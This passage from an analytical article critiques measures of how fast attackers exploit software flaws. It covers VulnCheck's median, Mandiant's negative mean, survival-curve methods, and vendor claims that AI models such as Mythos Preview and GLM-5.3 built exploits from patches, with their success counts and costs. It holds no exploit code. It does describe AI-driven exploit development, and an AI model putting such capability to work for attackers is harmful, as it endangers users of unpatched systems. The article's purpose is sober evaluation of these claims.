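Better monitoring can also shorten these times, because VulnCheck counts up to the first evidence of an attack, and defenders may now find that evidence sooner. Garrity found that attackers seemed to exploit security tools and developer tools faster than other kinds of software, so a year with more flaws in those tools could also have a lower median.

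The rapid growth in new CVEs could also lower the median. Suppose attackers exploit 1% of flaws in the first half-year after publication and another 1% in the second. Half of the flaws they exploit in any half-year will be new if the number of new CVEs is constant, but 59% will be new if that number has just grown by 45%, as it did in early 2026. The typical exploited flaw is then younger, even though attackers exploit flaws of any given age at the same rate as before.

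Garrity also counted exploited flaws by the date their CVEs appeared. Attackers exploited about 200 of the CVEs from the first half of 2026 within 31 days, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, which also appear to be half-year figures. These counts are better evidence about speed than the median, and they show no acceleration up to June. They can't rule out a change since then, when more capable models became available.

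An 80-day median isn't a safe patching deadline, either. A company that installed every patch 30 days after the CVE appeared would have been too late for more than a third of the flaws that attackers went on to exploit.

### How Mandiant's average became negative

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, measures time to exploit from the release of the patch. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates the mean for 2025 at minus seven days and interprets this as showing that attackers routinely exploit vulnerabilities before a patch exists.

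A negative mean time to exploit doesn't show that attackers usually exploit flaws before the patch, though they may well do so. For example, if attackers first used nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch, the mean would be minus seven days, but the median would be plus ten.

A mean of VulnCheck's data would be skewed in the opposite direction, toward longer times. If every flaw took the middle value of its range in the table, and the oldest flaws took six years, the mean for early 2026 would be about 450 days, compared with a median of 80. The 55 oldest flaws would account for more than half of that mean. Very long delays raise a mean and long-running zero-day attacks lower it, but a few of either have little effect on a median.

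Mandiant's sample also differs from VulnCheck's. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), its statistics come from the company's own investigations of targeted attacks. Espionage groups, which often use zero-days, probably carry out a larger share of these attacks than of the attacks on WordPress plugins that make up much of VulnCheck's list.

A 2020 Mandiant analysis found that 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. Xiao and colleagues cite it as a study of n-days. If it left out zero-days, comparing it with the new average would exaggerate the change, because n-days can't have a negative time to exploit.

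The negative average time to exploit is poor evidence that AI has made patch analysis faster. An attacker who exploits a flaw before the patch is released can't have learned about it from the patch, unless the fix was already visible in public source code, as with Firefox. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

### Flaws that nobody has exploited yet

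All these averages leave out the flaws that attackers never exploited, which are the great majority. Suppose attackers exploit only one of 100 flaws, and do so after 80 days, so the average time to exploit is 80 days. If AI then lets them exploit a second flaw after 200 days, the average rises to 140 days. Attackers have become more capable, but the higher average makes them look slower.

Laboratory results have the same weakness. Reporting that Mythos Preview built eight Firefox exploits in 12 hours leaves out the ten flaws for which it built none. Those ten might take a day or a month, or be impossible to exploit.

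Recent flaws also seem to be exploited faster than they really are, because the slow cases have not happened yet. Suppose that attackers eventually exploit 100 flaws from each year's CVEs: 40 within a month of publication, 30 during the rest of the first year and 30 later. An analyst who looks at flaws only a month old will find 40 exploited, all within a month. Among the exploited flaws from ten years ago, only 40% were exploited that quickly. Garrity marks the recent groups in his chart as incomplete for this reason. His 80-day median mostly avoids the problem, because it covers every flaw with new evidence of exploitation, however old.

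A better statistic is the share of all flaws that attackers have exploited by a given age. Medical researchers have long calculated survival in this way when some patients have only recently joined a study. The share still unexploited after several periods is

S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …,

where n is the number of unexploited flaws that analysts could observe throughout a period, and d is the number that attackers first exploited during it. For example, take 1,000 new flaws, of which attackers exploit 10 in the first month. Only 495 of the remaining flaws are old enough to follow for another two months, and attackers exploit five of those. The share still unexploited after three months is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, so attackers have exploited about 2%. The flaws that are still too new for the later period count in the first month and then drop out, without anyone assuming that they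 are safe.

Curves like this for 2024, 2025 and 2026 would show whether attackers were exploiting more flaws, exploiting them sooner, or both. The number of new CVEs would distort the comparison less directly, though many new minor flaws would still lower the curve.

### Two vendor claims

Anyday Security's *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 "exploited 200+" flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and the Linux kernel, starting from only the advisory and the patch. The company counts a flaw as exploited if the model produced at least a reproducible crash. It doesn't say how many of these became working exploits, and it says only that it tried "hundreds" of flaws.

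In Anthropic's results, Mythos Preview turned 57% of its Firefox crashes into exploits, while Opus 4.8 turned none of its Windows crashes into takeovers. At those rates, 200 crashes could become more than 100 exploits or none. Anyday describes at least one exploit, in which its system used a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code to gain higher privileges, for $48.65.

Anyday gives a median cost of $25.42. That may be right for a successful run, but buyers would also need to know what failed runs cost and how much work Anyday's staff put into the system. The company gives no times. It says the model started from the same point as an attacker on the day a fix ships. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how soon after the fix an exploit would be ready.

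The company also found no public exploit for 80% of the flaws it had built working exploits for. This makes it less likely that the model was copying, although an exploit can exist without being public. Anyday sells access to this work, so it has an interest in convincing defenders that they need it. But it offers the exploits to verified defenders, who could at least check whether they work.

The second claim is about attack records. Rapid7 (2026) reports that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its entry in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 days. VulnCheck's median for 2025 was 120 days, 24 times as long.

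Most of this gap could come from the choice of flaws. Rapid7 presents the median alongside a count of newly disclosed, high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation, which rose from 71 to 146 in a year. If the median covers only flaws like these, it leaves out old ones that attackers have just started using. VulnCheck's median for 2025 would fall from 120 days to less than a month if it left out every flaw more than a year old.

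The end point is a problem too, because the date a vulnerability enters CISA's catalogue depends on how fast CISA works as well as how fast attackers do. If CISA confirmed reports 3.5 days faster, Rapid7's median could fall from 8.5 to 5.0 days with no change in the attacks. Measuring attackers' speed would require the date of the first known attack. Rapid7 also sells detection and response services, so a shrinking window supports its sales pitch, though the same is true of most companies that collect such data.

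### What people would have needed

Claiming that AI has cut exploit writing from weeks to hours requires knowing how long people take to do the same work. Xiao and colleagues did not time any human experts on the patches they used. They compare their results with past cases, including the 2017 WannaCry worm, which struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and a 2023 public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw, which took about two weeks to appear.

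Neither figure measures how long an expert needed to write an exploit. WannaCry used EternalBlue, an exploit that existed before Microsoft released the patch, so none of the 59 days were spent writing an exploit from the patch. The author of a public exploit may have started late, worked on it for two days or waited before publishing. People who study patches for a living would probably agree that the work often takes days or weeks, but without a measurement no one can reliably say by what factor AI has shortened it.

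To compare experts with agents, a tester could give both the same patches, tools and success criterion. The tester should record elapsed time and hours of human work separately, because an agent that runs overnight may save little elapsed time but a lot of labour. The test should also include experts who use an agent, since skilled attackers are likely to work that way.

Failed attempts can greatly change the estimated time to exploit. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to write each exploit. An agent succeeds on four of ten flaws, and each flaw takes two hours of human set-up and review, even when the agent fails.

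| What the user wants | Hours without the agent | Hours with the agent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exploit, counting only a successful attempt | 40 | 2 | 95% |
| One exploit for any flaw, counting failures | 40 | 5 | 88% |
| Exploits for all ten flaws | 400 | 260 | 35% |

The saving in the first row is the most likely to appear in an announcement, but nobody gets it unless they know in advance which attempts will succeed. An attacker who can use any of the ten gets the saving in the second row. A company that wants to test its defences against all ten gets the saving in the third row, because it has to write the other six by hand.

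Few published cases report human time. Kumari describes one that does, in which Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into an exploit after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of its own work, at a cost of $20.40.

This is consistent with Epoch AI's failure on Chrome at about 5,000 times the cost, because Anthropic's researchers chose two known flaws and told the model about them, whereas Epoch AI's model had to find its own. A specialist gave the 20 minutes of guidance, and a beginner might need far longer. The result is also a single success, and it wasn't compared with a person working alone. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it competes with Z.ai and was warning about the release of Z.ai's model. Reporting the 20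 minutes is still more useful than reporting only "eight hours", because it shows how little of the work a person did.

### A form for restating a claimed reduction

A reader can test a claim about speed by trying to rewrite it in this form:

- Starting from [event and information], [agent or attackers] reached [end point] on [number] of [all flaws tried or observed] within [time].
- This cost [money, including failures] and took [hours] of human set-up, help and review.
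- [People or an earlier period] took [time] between the same start and end, on [the same or comparable flaws].
- The figures come from [organisation], which sells [product].

If nobody has measured the time in the third line, the claim isn't evidence of a reduction, though it may be good evidence of how fast an agent is. The table applies the form to three of the claims above.

| Claim | Restated |
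|---|---|
| Mythos Preview wrote 18 Windows exploits, the first in 31 minutes | Starting from the old and new Windows files and the advisory, Mythos Preview caused crashes through 18 of 21 flaws in under six hours, for about $2,200. It took over the machine through eight. Nobody timed people on the same flaws. Anthropic sells the model. |
| GLM-5.3 exploited more than 200 flaws | Starting from the advisory and the patch, GLM-5.3 reached at least a crash on more than 200 flaws out of an unstated number, in an unstated time. There is no human comparison. Anyday sells access to the exploits. |
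| Attackers now need five days, down from 8.5 | Among flaws that CISA listed, the median time from publication to listing fell by 3.5 days. The figure doesn't show when attacks began or how many flaws attackers never used. Rapid7 sells detection and response services. |
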